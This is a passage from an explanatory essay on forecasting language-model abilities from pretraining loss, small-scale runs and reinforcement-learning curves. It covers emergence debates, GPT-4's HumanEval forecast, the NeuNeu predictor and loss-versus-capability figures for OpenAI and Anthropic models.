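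How two training sets compare by loss and score depends on which text the loss is measured on. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, both large text collections. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss, presumably because C4 contains little code and a model can complete everyday passages without it. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training set looked better. These results are consistent with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, since the models were trained on different data.

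Small differences in set-up can matter as much. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, the Allen Institute's comparison of 25 datasets. On a test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in Gadre's runs but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, the yes-or-no test on which DataDecide's small models predicted little better than guessing, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in DataDecide's. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the missing trend to DataDecide's models covering too narrow a range of losses. Some tasks that seem unpredictable may therefore show a trend when tested on a wider range of models.

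Poor tuning may account for more of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. When the researchers tried 4 settings per size, they could see no scaling law in the loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Task scores are affected by this noise and also have noise of their own. The 39% figure therefore describes current practice on one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may raise it.

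### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

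| Probability of each token being right | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the GPT-3 models' improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option ranks first.

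The argument is sound for tasks of this kind, and an engineer can use it to predict a pass rate by extrapolating the smooth quantity and converting the result. The jump still matters, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all, so the right-hand column describes what the user experiences.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, reports that on some tasks, even under continuous metrics, models perform at chance until their loss falls below a threshold and then improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho likewise cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues for tasks that stay "stubbornly emergent".

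On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, as Schaeffer and others described in a follow-up. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the smooth measure improves but the model starts getting the question wrong. Forecasting the score would require tracking the probability of every option, and those of the wrong options follow much less regular trends.

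### GPT-4's coding forecast and the task that reversed

OpenAI had already put the smooth-quantity idea to use before that debate began. Besides GPT-4's loss, its 2023 technical report forecast how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecast came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For a group of problems, the report fitted

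average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a value of 6.9, and one that solves it once in ten has a value of 2.3, though both would usually fail on a single try.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Predictions recorded in advance are stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards. But the method uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model must solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can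 therefore forecast improvement only in abilities the small models already have.

The same report includes a task whose trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to decide whether taking it was right. The correct answer depends on the odds, not the result, so a bet with a 90% chance of a large loss was a mistake even if the person won. Scores fell as models grew, up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline. An engineer knows from other pipes that the trend for laminar flow ends near a Reynolds number of 2,000, but nobody had a second family of models that had already shown the reversal on this task.

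### Learning the shape of the curves

If no single formula describes all tasks, one option is to train a network to learn from past runs how scores tend to develop. NeuNeu, the January 2026 network that Hu and colleagues used to rank training runs, takes this approach. Its inputs are the history of a model's scores on a task, with the amount of compute between measurements, and the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 words of held-out text.

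The average loss does not show how well a model predicts each word. A model that gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss, about 0.69, as one that gives them 0.25 and 1.0, but the second model predicts one word with certainty and the other less well than the first model does.

Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, covering six model sizes between 90 million and 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each task, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. NeuNeu was also more accurate than the fitted curves on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a partly recurrent design, where the curves'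 errors were about four times as large as on familiar models. NeuNeu's 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network on the history of scores, and the rest came from the individual word probabilities. A version that received the average loss, which laboratories usually track, did no better than one that received no loss at all. The scores were therefore more useful than the average loss for predicting the rest of a run.

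NeuNeu can make its predictions only after the first fifth of a large run, when the laboratory has already made most of its decisions about size and data. All its tasks are classification tasks, in which the model picks from given options, and programming or mathematical proof may develop differently. BoolQ remained difficult to predict, and NeuNeu's error of 5.3 points was slightly worse than that of one formula-based method. Because NeuNeu learns from past runs, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict an ability that none of the models in those runs acquired.

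### What reinforcement learning adds

The evidence so far concerns models that have only learned to predict text. Companies then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A base model may solve a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, and reinforcement learning can make it succeed routinely. It can also teach the model to work through a problem at length and check its steps before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains, because it is calculated before reinforcement learning and from one-token predictions that give the model no time to reason. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss.

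Kaplan made the same point in the December 2026 article that published Anthropic's losses. The article is about whether companies should use loss to limit the pace of AI development, and it shows loss alongside Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as an aggregate measure of language model capability. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's charts.

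| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies use different test data, so losses can be compared only within one company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

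The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o, which would explain the nearly equal losses. That makes the comparison almost a controlled experiment, with pretraining held fixed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it reflects the extra computation that reasoning models use on each answer, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributes. The scores look reliable, since Epoch AI's public index gives 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3.

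Loss is still informative when a company improves pretraining and reinforcement learning together. 机器之心 also gives losses and scores for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Their losses fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and their scores rose from 169.9 to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss had the higher score. But ordering the models by date would have predicted the higher score about as well, so Mowshowitz's question about causation applies here too.

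The same fall in loss also does not always bring the same gain in score. 机器之心 reports that, in Cotra and Denain's analysis, the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up more in 2026 than the rise in the capability index did. Kaplan adds that a developer could make the loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A laboratory might also make such a change without meaning to mislead anyone, and its losses would then no longer be comparable with its earlier ones.

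Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves of score against compute to reinforcement learning runs totalling over 400,000 processor-hours in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). A curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted its later performance well, up to 100,000 processor-hours. Each curve has a ceiling, and some changes to the training method raised the ceiling while others only brought the model to it sooner. A method that does better in a small run can therefore level off at a lower score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that a model with about a trillion parameters improved in proportion to the logarithm of compute for a long stretch. A score with a maximum of 100% can't keep rising this way forever, so the stretch is presumably the middle of an S-curve.

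### Which outcomes can be matched or extrapolated

| Outcome | What small runs provide | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate at a greater width | Similarity law, approximate | Suitable scaling rules, and no shift like the one at width 8,192 |
| Shape of the loss curve | Similarity law, approximate | Same tokens per parameter, AdamW timescale and schedule |
| Task scores before reinforcement learning | Similarity law, but only at losses the small model can reach | Same training data |
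| Final loss | Fitted trend | Same recipe |
| Pass rate on problems that small models sometimes solve | Fitted trend | A smooth measure of success |
| Score later in a reinforcement-learning run | Fitted trend | Same training method, with enough of the run to estimate the ceiling |
| Loss at which a new ability appears | Neither | |
| Ability after a new kind of reinforcement learning | Neither | |

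The third row comes closest to the pipe engineer's remedy of raising the speed. A high learning rate can cause some of a large model's training faults in a small one, but no one has found a setting that gives a small model the abilities of a large one trained on the same text.
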